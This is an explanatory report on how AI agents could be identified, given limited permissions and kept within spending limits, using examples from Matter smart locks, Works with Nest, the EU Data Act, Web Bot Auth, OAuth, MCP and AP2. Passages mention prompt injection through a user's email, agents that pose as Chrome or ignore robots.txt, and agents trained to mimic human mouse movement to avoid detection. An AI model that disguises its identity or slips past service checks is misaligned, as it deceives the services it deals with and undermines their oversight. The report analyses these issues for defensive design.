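Smart-home companies opened many of their products without a law requiring it. For years, a light bulb or door lock often worked only with its maker's app or with whichever big platform the maker had chosen to support. In 2019, Amazon, Apple and Google joined an industry group, now called the Connectivity Standards Alliance, to write a common standard. The first version of the standard, Matter, came out in November 2022, and the latest, 1.6, in June 2026, according to the Matter Handbook. Matter lets one company's lock take commands from another company's controller, the app or hub that runs a household's devices, such as Apple Home or Google Home.

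The Matter standard has opened the basic functions of many devices. It is a useful model for AI agents because each device keeps a list of who may do what and blocks everything else. But many advanced features still depend on support from the controller's manufacturer, which no law requires.

### Ana installs a lock

Suppose Ana buys a Matter lock so that a neighbour can feed her cat while she is away. She opens Apple Home on her phone and scans the code that came with the lock. The controller then checks that the lock is genuine, in steps that the Matter Handbook's *Attestation* sets out:

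1. The controller sends the lock a random number, and the lock signs it with a secret key. The number is new each time, so a counterfeit can't reuse an old reply.
2. The lock presents a certificate, unique to that one device, that names its maker and model. The controller confirms that the signature matches the certificate.
3. The controller traces the certificate back to a root certificate and checks that the Alliance's members have approved that root.
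4. The lock presents a statement, signed by the Alliance, that its model passed Matter's tests. The controller checks this signature too.

The list of approved roots is in a public database, the Distributed Compliance Ledger. According to Silicon Labs, a chip maker, manufacturers add details of their products, and the Alliance's certification centre records which software versions have passed. Nordic Semiconductor, another chip maker, warns in *Matter Distributed Compliance Ledger* that controllers may refuse a device that is missing from the ledger.

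The lock can now join Ana's fabric, a group of devices that trust the same certificate issuer. It creates a new pair of keys, keeps the private one, and receives a membership certificate for the public one. From then on, it identifies itself to the other members with that certificate, as the Matter Handbook's *The Fabric* explains.

During set-up, the lock has to prove that it is certified, but the controller doesn't. Anyone with the set-up code can add a new lock to a controller, including a hobbyist who wrote the controller's software. This keeps Matter open to small controller makers. It also makes Matter less helpful for Ana's flight, where the agent is in the controller's position and the airline needs proof about the agent.

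### Permissions that the lock enforces

Each entry in the lock's access-control list names who may act, on which part of the device, and with what privilege. According to Matter.js, a software library that reproduces parts of the specification, there are four main privileges, and each includes the ones before it. The Matter SDK's *Access Control Guide* explains that, by default, a controller needs View to read something and Operate to give a command. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.2 Application Cluster Specification* (2023) sets stricter requirements for some lock settings.

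| Privilege | What it allows on Ana's lock |
|---|---|
| View | Seeing whether the door is locked |
| Operate | Locking or unlocking the door |
| Manage | Changing how soon the door relocks by itself |
| Administer | Changing how many wrong codes the lock tolerates, and deciding who holds each privilege |

If an agent with only View access tries to unlock the door, the lock rejects the command. Unlike a shared password, this limit keeps the agent from opening the door even if a stranger fools it with instructions hidden in Ana's email.

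The permissions are still rather coarse. An entry can cover a group of related functions but not a single command, so Ana can't let an agent lock the door without also letting it unlock the door. The entry also has no expiry date. Ana can set tighter limits on her neighbour, because some locks can restrict a person's keypad code to certain hours on certain days. Some locks can also require a code with each remote command, which would probably let Ana put an agent on a schedule too.

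Matter 1.6 lets a controller send a thermostat a suggestion that lasts for a limited time. Under earlier versions, the controller sent a command, which the thermostat might follow even if Ana had just set it by hand. The thermostat now compares the suggestion with Ana's preferences and recent changes, and gives a standard explanation if it doesn't follow the suggestion, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*.

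If Ana saved her €150 limit in her airline account, the airline could similarly reject a €190 change even if her agent had overlooked the fee. But the airline would have to choose to build this feature. Ana owns her lock, and Consumer Reports' *The Aqara Smart Lock U400 Detects When You Get Home* (2026) points out that Matter devices keep working even if their maker goes out of business. But her airline account exists only on the airline's computers, so the airline decides whose rules to enforce there.

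### Several controllers, one lock

Ana's partner prefers Google Home. The lock can stay in Apple Home as well, because a Matter device can belong to several fabrics at once. Ana uses Apple Home to make the lock accept a new controller for a short time, and Google Home then adds the lock to a second fabric. Apple and Google do not need to trust each other or make a deal.

However, a controller that adds a device in this way automatically becomes an administrator of it, according to Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter multiple fabrics feature*. An AI agent that joined as a new controller would therefore get every privilege in the table, even if Ana only wanted it to check the door. To give it View alone, she would have to add it to a fabric she already has. She can do that only if the fabric's controller supports it, which it may not if the agent is made by a rival company.

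The lock keeps a list of its fabrics so that users can see which companies have administrator rights. Any administrator can remove a fabric, which deletes the lock's data for that fabric. Before removing another company's fabric, a controller must get the user's explicit consent, and it should tell the other company if it can. Otherwise, according to a warning reproduced in Matter.js, the user may notice only that the old controller keeps failing to reach the device. Matter.js also recommends cancelling any open invitation to new controllers before and after the removal, in case a malicious controller uses one to add itself back.

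The consent rule has a weakness, because the controller removing its rival is also the one that asks the user for consent, and the lock can't check what Ana agreed to. Removal also can't guarantee that a company deletes the copies on its own servers. Similarly, an agent provider could still have Ana's old emails after she cancelled its access.

Matter 1.6 adds another way to share devices, called Joint Fabric. Several controllers run one fabric together, and any device Ana adds becomes available to all of them. She can remove one controller and the devices stay on the fabric. A similar arrangement would be convenient for agents, since a user could switch providers without reconnecting every account. It would be less suitable for someone who wants each agent to see only a few accounts.

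Makers can also withhold functions, even from an administrator. For example, an internet provider that manages a customer's router may want the customer's consent before another company changes the router's settings. The router must then list the restricted functions, and the controller can request a review. Within an hour of acknowledging the request, the router has to report the result or give the user a next step, such as answering an email. Websites could usefully copy this process, because when Amazon blocks Muse, the user gets a notice but no standard way to ask for an exception.

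### Certified, but missing features

The Alliance certifies a device only if it fits one of Matter's approved types. The first version covered locks, lights, plugs and thermostats. The Alliance added robot vacuums and smoke alarms in October 2023, and cameras in November 2025. The delay for cameras mattered because they are among the most popular smart-home products. Companies shipped more than 140 million smart cameras and video doorbells in 2025, according to ABI Research's *CSA Announces the Release of Matter 1.5*.

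Even when Matter covers a device, it may not cover everything the device does. The specification makes a short list of door lock functions mandatory and leaves the rest optional, including keypad codes and schedules. Kwikset's *What Is Matter?* compares the lock maker's own app with four big platforms. In January 2026, it indicated that none of the four could schedule access codes and that Alexa and Google Home users could not add or remove codes. Matter had included optional schedules since at least 2023, so the standard did not prevent the platforms from supporting them.

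Consumer Reports reviewer Daniel Wroclawski ran into similar trouble with another Matter lock in January 2026. He could not create extra codes in Apple Home until he deleted an old lock from the app. Google Home let him create a code for himself but not for anyone else, and Samsung's SmartThings would not open the page for codes. The maker's own app worked properly. This is one reviewer's experience, but Wroclawski has covered smart homes for over a decade and writes that such glitches are common.

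Platforms are also slow to adopt new versions. In June 2026, Apple Home still lacked some features from Matter 1.4, then about a year and a half old, according to MacRumors' *Matter 1.6 Announced With NFC Setup, Cross-Ecosystem Device Sharing, and Smarter Thermostats* (2026). Terry White complains in *Why Matter Still Sucks in 2026* (2026) that buyers of newer devices have to go back to the maker's app for the advanced features. The Alliance lets companies adopt each version on their own timelines.

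An airline could likewise adopt MCP, let agents look up flight times and nothing else, and truthfully advertise that it works with agents.

Matter does not move a household's routines from one controller to another. If Ana has set Alexa to lock the door and turn down the heating at 11 p.m., she has to recreate that routine when she switches to Google Home. Her history of requests to Alexa also stays with Amazon. Switching AI agents could be even harder, because an agent that has worked for a user for two years may know preferences the user never wrote down.

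Certification also costs money. A company must join the Alliance before it can certify a product, according to the Matter Handbook. When Matter launched, the cheapest membership that allowed certification cost roughly $7,000 a year, before testing fees. That is a serious expense for someone who wants to sell 200 homemade sensors, though trivial for Samsung. US telephone makers also had to pay for tests, but the FCC ran their registration programme, and they did not have to join a group that included their largest competitors.

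Good figures on how many people use Matter are scarce. The Alliance said in *Matter 1.4 Enables More Capable Smart Homes*, its announcement of the November 2024 version, that Matter products were in millions of homes. But many of those households may control the products through the manufacturer's app and never use Matter.

### Google shuts Works with Nest

A company that voluntarily opens its products can close them again. In 2014, Google's subsidiary Nest, which makes thermostats and cameras, launched Works with Nest, a programme that gave outside developers an API for Nest devices. This allowed a smart light to turn off when the thermostat detected that everyone had left. In May 2019, Google announced that it would end the programme on August 31.

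The closure of Nest's API threatened products including Philips Hue lights and IFTTT, a service that links apps and devices through simple rules. It also affected people who ran their own controllers. In *Nest to turn off their API* (2019), Home Assistant, a project that makes free home-control software, complained that users would lose access to "your own data, that Google has collected in your home".

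Google directed developers to Works with Google Assistant, which it said already worked with more than 30,000 devices from over 3,500 brands. Those figures measure how many devices Google's assistant could control, not how much access other companies would have to Nest. HiddenWires' *Google discontinues Works With Nest Program* reported that only a few thoroughly vetted partners would get additional data, and only with the customer's permission.

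Google had some good reasons for the change. Tom's Guide's *Google Backtracks on Ending 'Works With Nest'* reports that it promised security audits of its partners and let users choose which devices to share, so that a security company could see the outdoor cameras but not the one in the nursery. An AI agent's user would want these protections too. But Google could have added them to Works With Nest, and it had an obvious interest in getting people to run their homes through its own assistant.

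After complaints, Google partly backed down. It let existing connections continue until the user moved to a Google account, but allowed no new ones after August, as How-To Geek's *What the End of Works With Nest Means for You* explains. In 2020 it opened a new programme that gave individuals access to their own Nest devices for $5, and in 2023 it shut the old one. Developers who had spent years building on Nest's API had little say in these changes, because Google had no legal duty to keep the API open.

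Matter makes this kind of reversal harder, since a controller can reach the device without going through the maker's API. The maker could still remove functions in a software update.

### A legal right to the data

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, would have given Nest's European users some protection. It covers connected products, such as thermostats and tractors. Users can ask for any data their product generates that the maker can readily obtain. The maker must provide it free of charge and, where relevant and technically feasible, continuously and in real time. Users can also have the maker send the data to another company, and the maker may charge that company reasonable compensation.

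If Ana lives in Lisbon, she could therefore tell her lock's maker to send her agent's provider a record of when the door opened. The provider could not use that record to develop a competing lock. Ana would have no right to conclusions the maker drew from the record, such as a guess that she works nights. Very small makers are mostly exempt, and a maker can restrict access that would seriously endanger people's safety.

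Gatekeepers can't receive data under this right. Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta are gatekeepers, so Ana could not use the Data Act to send her lock's records to Muse. The law also forbids Meta from paying her to download the records and hand them over. As with FIDA, the worry is how much these companies already know about people. But a gatekeeper can still get the data in other lawful ways, such as a contract with the maker, so the exclusion makes little difference to Google if Ana already runs her lock through Google Home.

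The Data Act's main limitation for agents is that it only provides read access. Ana's agent could learn that her front door is unlocked, but the Act wouldn't require the maker to let the agent lock it. PSD2 went further by making banks accept payment orders from licensed firms. A mandate to accept commands for locks would need similar rules on who may send them and who pays if a burglar gets in. For now, Ana's agent can operate the lock only if a company chooses to let it, through Matter or the company's own API.

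### Voice assistants since the 2022 inquiry

In January 2022 the European Commission finished an inquiry into internet-connected consumer devices that gathered information from more than 200 companies. It found that Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri led the European market for general voice assistants. Device makers complained that Amazon, Google and Apple each set their own technical requirements, which other companies had to meet. Some also reported restrictions that stopped them from offering two assistants on the same device. Because people reached services through the assistant, its maker could collect data on both the people and the services, and favour its own services.

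Matter has partly addressed the first of these complaints. A lock maker can now build to one specification, which the Alliance's members write. But Amazon, Google and Apple still decide which parts their platforms support.

The law has changed less for the assistants themselves. The DMA, which the EU adopted later in 2022, lists virtual assistants among the services that can make a company a gatekeeper. But the Commission's first designations, in 2023, included no voice assistants. The three companies became gatekeepers because of other products, such as Amazon's marketplace and Apple's App Store. Most of the DMA's duties apply only to designated products.

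The inquiry's concern about assistants that favour their makers' own services matters more now that assistants can shop. Matter lets Ana's lock take commands from Alexa and Apple Home at the same time, but it doesn't let her run Siri on her Amazon speaker or choose which shop the speaker tries first when she asks it to order cat food.

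## How can a service tell which agent is calling and for whom?

A Matter lock recognises Ana's controllers because she introduced them to it herself. Nobody has introduced her agent to her airline. When a request to change her flight arrives, the airline may want to know four things:

- which software sent the request
- which company answers for that software
- which customer the software is acting for
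- whether that customer is a real person

Knowing one of these doesn't reveal the others. The main methods compare as follows:

| Method | Software | Company | Customer | Real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | Claim only | Claim only | No | No |
| Signed web request | No | Only the web address that vouches for it | No | No |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | No | Yes, one that Visa has vetted | Sometimes | No |
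| Open-banking certificate plus bank login | No | Yes, a licensed firm | Yes | Usually |
| Agent identity card (a research proposal) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anonymous token | No | No | No, deliberately | Probably |

Open banking does this best, partly because the law already requires banks to check who their customers are, which most shops don't do and don't need to do.

### Labels that anyone can copy

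Many website owners post rules for bots in robots.txt, a text file that lists bots by name and the pages each should avoid. Jesus and Morrison, in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, report that 78% of the popular sites Cloudflare scanned had one, though most owners had written theirs for search engines. The file only works if a bot looks up its own name and follows the rules. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 agents, those that carry out tasks for users often ignore such rules. This is partly defensible, since a browser doesn't check robots.txt when a person clicks a link either.

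The label in a user-agent string is easy to fake. A scraper can use ChatGPT's label, and an agent can use Chrome's. Some agents have an innocent reason to do this. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent built on Chrome's underlying software may need a matching label for pages to display properly. But an airline then can't tell the agent from ordinary customers using Chrome.

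Some agent providers publish the internet addresses their agents use, so a service can also check whether a request comes from one of them. Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) warns that addresses change and that several services may share one. The check doesn't help if the agent runs in Ana's own browser, because its requests then come from her home connection.

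If an agent doesn't identify itself, its behaviour may still reveal that it is an agent. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors could book a flight, shop or post in a forum. They ran seven agents through these tasks, 1,000 times each, and had 56 students do the same tasks. Some agents pasted text instead of typing it, or jumped straight to a button without moving the mouse across the page. A classifier trained on such behaviour detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection detected only one.

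The classifier had seen examples of all seven agents, so it might do worse with a new one. Providers could also train their agents to move the mouse more like people. Cloudflare has since launched a tool that tracks scrolling, typing rhythm and mouse movement throughout a visit, according to The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots*. Detecting agents this way requires tracking every human visitor too. It could also mistake people with unusual habits for agents, such as a blind customer who never uses a mouse.

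### Signing each request

The airline can check a digital signature. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the holder of the private key can make one.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing web requests in 2024, called HTTP Message Signatures. Its Web Bot Auth project adapts this method for bots and agents. For Ana's flight, it would work like this:

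1. The agent provider publishes its public key at an address on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page from the airline, it adds three lines to the request. One gives the address where the airline can find the key. Another lists what the signature covers and when it expires. The last is the signature itself.
3. The airline fetches the key, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature. A company that filters the airline's traffic can do this instead.
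4. The airline decides what to do. Akamai's *The new reality of automated traffic* explains that the filtering company's customers can allow a verified bot, challenge it, slow it down or block it.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier (Cloudflare) and Major (Google) state that a signature doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a plausible web address, sign every request correctly, and move to a new address after getting caught.

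The signature is still useful because it lets a service build up a history. If requests signed from one address have caused no trouble for six months, the airline has some reason to trust the next one. The signature also stops a scraper from posing as that agent to exploit its reputation.

The signature doesn't have to cover anything beyond the airline's domain name. If it covers nothing else, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same airline until it expires, which the draft recommends should happen within 24 hours. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and the content of the request, and it should do so before changing a flight. If a thief steals the private key, the provider can take down the public key, but airlines with a saved copy may keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

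The signer also may not be the company the airline needs to reach. Some agents use remote browsers rented from companies such as Browserbase. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* calls these "signed agents", and the platform hosting the browser signs their requests. If Ana's agent booked the wrong flight this way, the signature would lead the airline to the browser company, which might know little about the booking. The IETF draft lets the agent and the browser each add a signature, but the two signatures wouldn't prove that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

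A signature also doesn't show that an AI model is involved. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a simple script can use an agent's identity too, and proposes a separate way to verify that a model is involved. That might matter to a website built only for AI agents, but an airline has little reason to care whether it is dealing with a model or a script, as long as the right flight is changed.

### Telling a shop who the customer is

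Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, in October 2025. It builds on Web Bot Auth and adds information that shops need. Visa vets the agent and makes its public key available to shops. Each signed request shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and contains a one-time number so that nobody can reuse the signature.

The agent can also attach signed details about the customer, such as a disguised version of an email address. A shop that already has Ana's email address can disguise it the same way and check whether the two match. If they do, the shop can treat her as a returning customer, with her usual delivery address and loyalty points.

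This is an improvement for shops, but they have to rely on the agent provider to attach the right customer's details. A signature would show that nobody had altered the details on the way, but they could still be wrong. The protocol is also less useful for services that don't sell anything, such as a forum or a public library's catalogue.

### Licences that a bank can check

European banks have a stronger way to identify outside firms. A firm that wants to read Ana's account presents a digital certificate from an approved issuer. The certificate lists the firm's name, licence number and regulator, and the kinds of access its licence allows. The bank can look the firm up in public registers kept by national regulators and the European Banking Authority. Ana identifies herself separately when she logs in.

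The bank therefore knows whom to complain to and that a regulator has checked the firm's insurance. It can't learn either of these things from a signed web request.

The weak point is that records can be out of date. After a regulator withdraws a firm's licence, the firm's certificate may keep working until its issuer finds out and cancels it. The European register depends on national regulators to send updates. A careful bank therefore has to check both the certificate and the licence. The UK made this easier by running one directory for the whole system.

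A certificate identifies a firm rather than an agent. If Ana's agent provider reaches her bank through a licensed aggregator, the certificate may name only the aggregator. It would also remain valid if the provider replaced the agent's model.

### Identity cards for agents

Some researchers want to give each agent its own credentials. They often combine decentralised identifiers, which an agent can prove it controls without relying on one central register, with verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder. For example, a testing company could issue a credential stating that an agent had passed its security test, and any airline that trusted the company could check the signature. *Proof-of-Agentness* describes several such proposals, including AgentDID, which takes this general approach.

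*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card that covers an agent's developer, its code, the company operating it and the setting in which it runs. Each part has a separate signature, so an attacker who broke into the operator's systems could not pass off a different program as the developer's.

The card is more informative than a web address, but it is still a proposal, and Zou and colleagues have left performance tests and detailed proofs for later papers. An airline that knew exactly which code an agent runs would still know fairly little about how the agent will behave, and none of the card's four parts identifies Ana.

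### Few agents sign their requests

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. The working group had planned to submit its main specifications for approval by the end of April 2026, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. The group did not adopt the current draft until September 1.

In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on AI agent standards in February 2026, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on agent identity. The proposal focuses on agents inside organisations, where one employer can control both the agent and the systems it uses. Ana's case is harder because her agent's provider and her airline may have no relationship.

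Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six openly used labels like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. The index predates Muse and Dots, so this may have changed. Search Engine Journal describes adoption of Web Bot Auth as almost zero outside Cloudflare's own sites, but that probably understates the standard's popularity. The description refers to websites that publish keys, and as Jesus and Morrison point out, a site only needs to publish keys if it sends out its own bots.

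The security company HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew nearly eightyfold in a year, according to Fortune (2026).

### Why would an honest agent hide?

An agent that identifies itself is easier to block, as Perplexity's shopping assistant would have been on Amazon. The Next Web reports that since September 15, new websites using Cloudflare have by default blocked users' agents from any page that carries ads. A provider that labels its agents honestly will lose access to those pages unless the site's owner changes the setting.

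Suppose an agent's users want to shop at 100 websites. Forty of them block every agent they can identify. The other 60 admit agents that sign their requests and block any that they catch hiding. An agent that signs gets into 60 sites, while one that hides gets into 80 if the sites catch only one hidden agent in five. Signing would be better if the sites caught half of the hidden agents, since hiding would then get the agent into only 50. It would also be better if nearly all of the 40 dropped their bans.

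So services that want honest agents need to detect the dishonest ones, admit more of the honest ones, or both. Better detection alone would help shops keep out their competitors' agents just as much as it would help them stop fraud.

In July 2025, Cloudflare's bot programme started accepting signatures as proof of a bot's identity. On the same day, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default and testing a system for charging them. Crawlbase, which sells web-scraping tools and so has an interest in the matter, is suspicious of the timing. A publisher could reasonably reply that it can't charge a bot, or give it a discount, without knowing whose bot it is.

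Signing also poses a risk to people who don't use agents. Meunier and Major stress that a service can learn nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, since the sender may be a human using an ordinary browser. But if most agents sign their requests, services may be tempted to suspect anyone who doesn't.

### Can an agent vouch for Ana without naming her?

Ana can't be anonymous when her agent deals with her flight, because the airline has to find her booking. But she might want her agent to compare fares or read the news without revealing who she is. The transparency principle that Pattison and colleagues propose would allow this.

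Mozilla's *PACT* describes how visitors who use a private window or hide their internet address already run into block pages and repeated CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to keep out bots. In June 2026, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), which would let visitors prove that they are human, or an authorised bot, without logging in. The group plans to submit the design for standardisation, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*.

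As Techzine explains, sites that know their users well would issue the tokens, and browsers would present them elsewhere. Designs for anonymous tokens vary, but a simple one works like this:

1. Ana's browser picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to a shop where she has had an account for years.
2. The shop signs the disguised number, which it can't read.
3. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
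4. Her agent shows the number and the signature to a news site, which checks them with the shop's public key and records the number so that nobody can use it again.

In the classic version, the browser multiplies its number *m* by *r*<sup>*e*</sup>, where *r* is a random factor and *e* is part of the shop's public key. The shop signs by raising the result to a secret power *d*, chosen so that raising *r*<sup>*e*</sup> to it gives back *r*. The browser receives *m*<sup>*d*</sup> × *r* and divides by *r*, leaving the signature *m*<sup>*d*</sup>. Both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by a large public number. The shop doesn't see *m* or the final signature when it signs, so it can't connect the visit to Ana even if the news site later shows it both.

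The token shows that the shop once vouched for somebody. It doesn't show that this person sent the agent, because people can sell their tokens or have them stolen. The shop can limit the damage by issuing each customer only a few tokens a day. A token also hides Ana's identity less well if her agent signs its requests and only three people use that agent.

Subscriptions raise a similar problem. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that agents send websites a token linked to the user's existing subscription, without exposing the user's identity. But if Ana's agent sent the same token on every visit, the newspaper could still record everything she read, and it probably has her name in its billing records. To protect its readers' privacy, the newspaper could instead give each subscriber a monthly batch of anonymous tokens, each good for one article.

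### Who should keep the register?

A signature from an unknown address means little, so services will want a list of agents that someone has checked. Cloudflare already keeps one, which shows whether a bot's operator controls it directly or end users can control it. The company argues that the threat of losing trusted status across more than 20% of web domains will deter bad behaviour. It probably will, but a wrongly delisted agent would lose just as much, and Cloudflare also sells tools that block agents.

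Governments could run registers instead. Estonia decided in June 2026 to develop official "AI ID codes", which would record whom an agent acts for and what it may do, according to the Estonian government's *Prime Minister Michal* (2026). Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, want an independent legal register that ties every agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. They argue that technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but can't settle who is legally responsible for it.

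That is a good reason to require registration for agents that move large sums, but a weaker one for agents that check cinema times. Blycha and colleagues' recommendation that organisations admit only registered agents is therefore rather broad. Other countries would also have to recognise a national register before it could help an Estonian user at an American shop.

A less centralised option is to let anyone publish a list. Under the IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), an agent would publish a card stating its identity, its purpose, its keys and how many requests to expect from it. A register could then be a list of links to these cards. The airline could consult several lists, so an agent missing from one might still appear on another.

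A compulsory register could hurt small providers and people who run their own agents the most. Web Bot Auth doesn't require one. A student with a web address can publish a key and start signing requests the same day. An airline that has no history with the student's agent could still admit it at a low rate limit set for unknown agents. The limit would barely affect someone changing a flight, but it would make scraping a million fares impractical.

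Signing creates a privacy risk for these people that Muse's users don't face. If Ana ran her own agent and signed with her own key, every site it visited would see the same address and could connect her visits as reliably as if she had given her name. Meunier and Major therefore suggest that keys represent a company or a role instead of an individual, and that agents avoid long-lived identifiers where they can. Ana could use a different address for each site, but then no site could learn from another that her agent had behaved well.

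## How can a user delegate limited powers and take them back?

Even if Ana's airline knows whose agent is calling, it still has to find out what she has allowed the agent to do. The usual way to record this is OAuth, a standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without sharing their password. OAuth works well for apps with one fixed job, but agents need finer limits. Payment companies have gone furthest in building them. A signed spending limit lets Ana's bank block a €190 payment that exceeds it, but the bank can't tell whether she wanted that particular flight.

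### How OAuth works

Suppose Ana's agent needs access to her calendar:

1. The agent sends Ana's browser to a page run by her calendar service, along with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. Ana logs in on that page, reads the list and consents. The agent never sees her password.
3. The calendar service sends her browser back with a one-time code, which the agent's software exchanges for a token.
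4. The agent attaches the token to each request. The calendar service checks that the token is valid and covers what the agent is trying to do.
5. The token expires, often after about an hour. If the service also issued a refresh token, the agent can use it to get new tokens without asking Ana again, sometimes for months.
6. Ana can revoke the agent's access earlier in her calendar settings. The refresh token then stops working, though some services accept the last ordinary token until it expires.

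As with a Matter lock's access list, the service enforces the limits. But an ordinary token works for anyone who has it, including a thief. Some newer tokens work only with a secret key that the agent holds.

*AAuth* (2026), a draft protocol meant to complement OAuth, argues that OAuth remains the right choice where fixed permissions work well, but that its designers did not have newer uses in mind. In OAuth, a service's developers define the permissions, called scopes, in advance. Google's broadest calendar scope covers viewing, editing, sharing and permanently deleting every calendar the user can access. Google also offers narrower scopes, but none is limited to a specific task such as moving Thursday's flight to Friday.

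### How agents ask for more

MCP, the protocol through which agents call a service's tools, also uses OAuth. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), a service that receives a request without a token should reply with the permissions it requires, and the agent should ask the user for only those. If the agent has permission only to read Ana's booking but tries to change it, the airline can refuse and name the missing permission. The agent then asks Ana for it, a process called step-up authorisation.

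Each token works at only one service, which must not pass it on. A dishonest airline therefore couldn't use Ana's airline token at her bank.

An agent's permissions can still pile up over a long task unless its developers build in a way to give some of them up. When the agent requests a new permission, it should also request again those it already had, so that it doesn't lose any it still needs. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) explains that agents may need more permissions as a long task unfolds, and may keep working long after the user has left. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, so a service can adopt the protocol without any of these rules.

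### Finer permissions

Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 OAuth extension, replaces a general permission such as "make payments" with a structured description. An example in the standard authorises a payment of €123.50 to one named merchant.

Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance?* sketches a similar request for an agent that manages savings. Fixed fields list the kinds of account the agent can use. A written prompt tells it to move money from the current account to the savings account with the best interest rate when the current account's balance exceeds £5,000. Banks can easily check the fields, but two banks might interpret the same prompt differently. Nordic APIs acknowledges that a real version would need to put more of the instructions into fields so that banks could enforce them consistently.

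A token also needs to show that an agent is acting for Ana. If the agent uses her session, the airline's records won't show which changes she made herself. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro, Hardjono and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. One identifies the user, one describes the agent, and one records what this user has allowed this agent to do. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard based on OAuth, also recommends that agents act visibly on a user's behalf instead of impersonating them. It finds that existing standards work fairly well within one organisation but less well when agents work across organisations or delegate to other agents.

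Ana's agent might delegate the flight search to a specialist agent, which only needs to read timetables. If her agent forwards its own token, the specialist may also get the power to change her booking. Token Exchange, another OAuth extension, lets her agent swap its token for a weaker one and pass that on instead. The new token can identify both the user and the agent now acting. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), a draft with no official status, describes how to narrow an agent's authority through these exchanges and tie each token to one agent and one service.

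### Approving a payment before anyone knows the price

Since 2019, European law has required strong customer authentication for most online payments. The bank must check at least two of three things: something the customer knows, such as a PIN; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. It must also link the approval to a specific amount and payee, so that the approval becomes invalid if either changes.

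If Ana's bank asks her to approve a €190 payment to the airline, she can refuse. This is a good safeguard if she reads the amount, but she has to be available to respond. Although the law exempts some small and low-risk payments, Ana generally can't leave her agent to buy a ticket whose price she doesn't know yet.

Read access needs approval less often. In the EU, customers must normally authenticate again every 180 days to let an outside firm keep seeing their account data. In the UK, they reconfirm their consent with the firm every 90 days and don't have to log in to their bank again.

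UK customers can also approve payments in advance through variable recurring payments. The customer authenticates once and sets the payee, the largest single payment and the maximum total over a period such as a month. A firm can then make payments within those limits without asking again. The nine banks covered by the open banking order have had to offer this since 2022 for moving money between a customer's own accounts, and the industry has been working to extend it to bills.

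Suppose Ana's bank offered the same arrangement in euros and her airline accepted it. She could set a limit of €150 per payment and €150 for the month. The bank would reject the €190 payment. It would also stop her agent from paying €130 twice, because the €260 total would exceed the monthly limit.

### Ana signs an instruction

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) can also limit what the agent buys. Version 0.2, which Google released on April 28, 2026, according to PPC Land, added support for agent payments while the user is away. Google's example is buying scarce event tickets the moment they go on sale.

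AP2 uses two linked signed instructions, which it calls mandates. One covers the purchase and the other covers the payment. For Ana's flight, the process in AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* would go roughly like this:

1. The agent drafts the instructions. They name the airline, list the acceptable Friday flights, set a €150 limit and expire tonight.
2. A screen that the AI model doesn't control shows Ana these terms. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the software behind the screen signs them.
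3. Ana leaves. The agent picks a flight, and the airline sends back a signed offer with the final price.
4. The agent signs its acceptance of that offer. Ana's instructions name the agent's key, so a different agent can't use them.
5. The company that holds Ana's payment details compares the price with her limit before it releases anything. The airline checks the flight against her list.
6. The airline and its payment processor return signed receipts.

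If the price is €190, the process stops at step 5.

Neither system catches everything:

| What Ana's agent does | Variable recurring payment | AP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks the €60 fee and accepts €190 | Blocked | Blocked |
| Pays €130 twice | Second payment blocked | Against the rules, but payment companies don't have to check |
| Pays a stranger | Blocked | Blocked |
| Moves the wrong leg of the trip | Allowed | Blocked if Ana's instructions list the right flights |
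| Picks a €145 change when a €40 one would do | Allowed | Allowed if both flights are on the list |
| Gives up the Thursday seat too early | Allowed | Allowed |

To prevent double payment, AP2 forbids reusing an instruction until the agent has a receipt showing that the first attempt failed. Payment companies can reject duplicates, but AP2 doesn't require them to. A bank that keeps a running total is safer because it doesn't depend on the agent's software working properly.

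Companies can misread even a simple spending limit. AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the maximum in whole cents, so Ana's €150 limit would be written as 15000, but one of its examples sets a maximum of 100.50. If one company wrote the limit in cents and another read it in euros, Ana's agent could spend €15,000.

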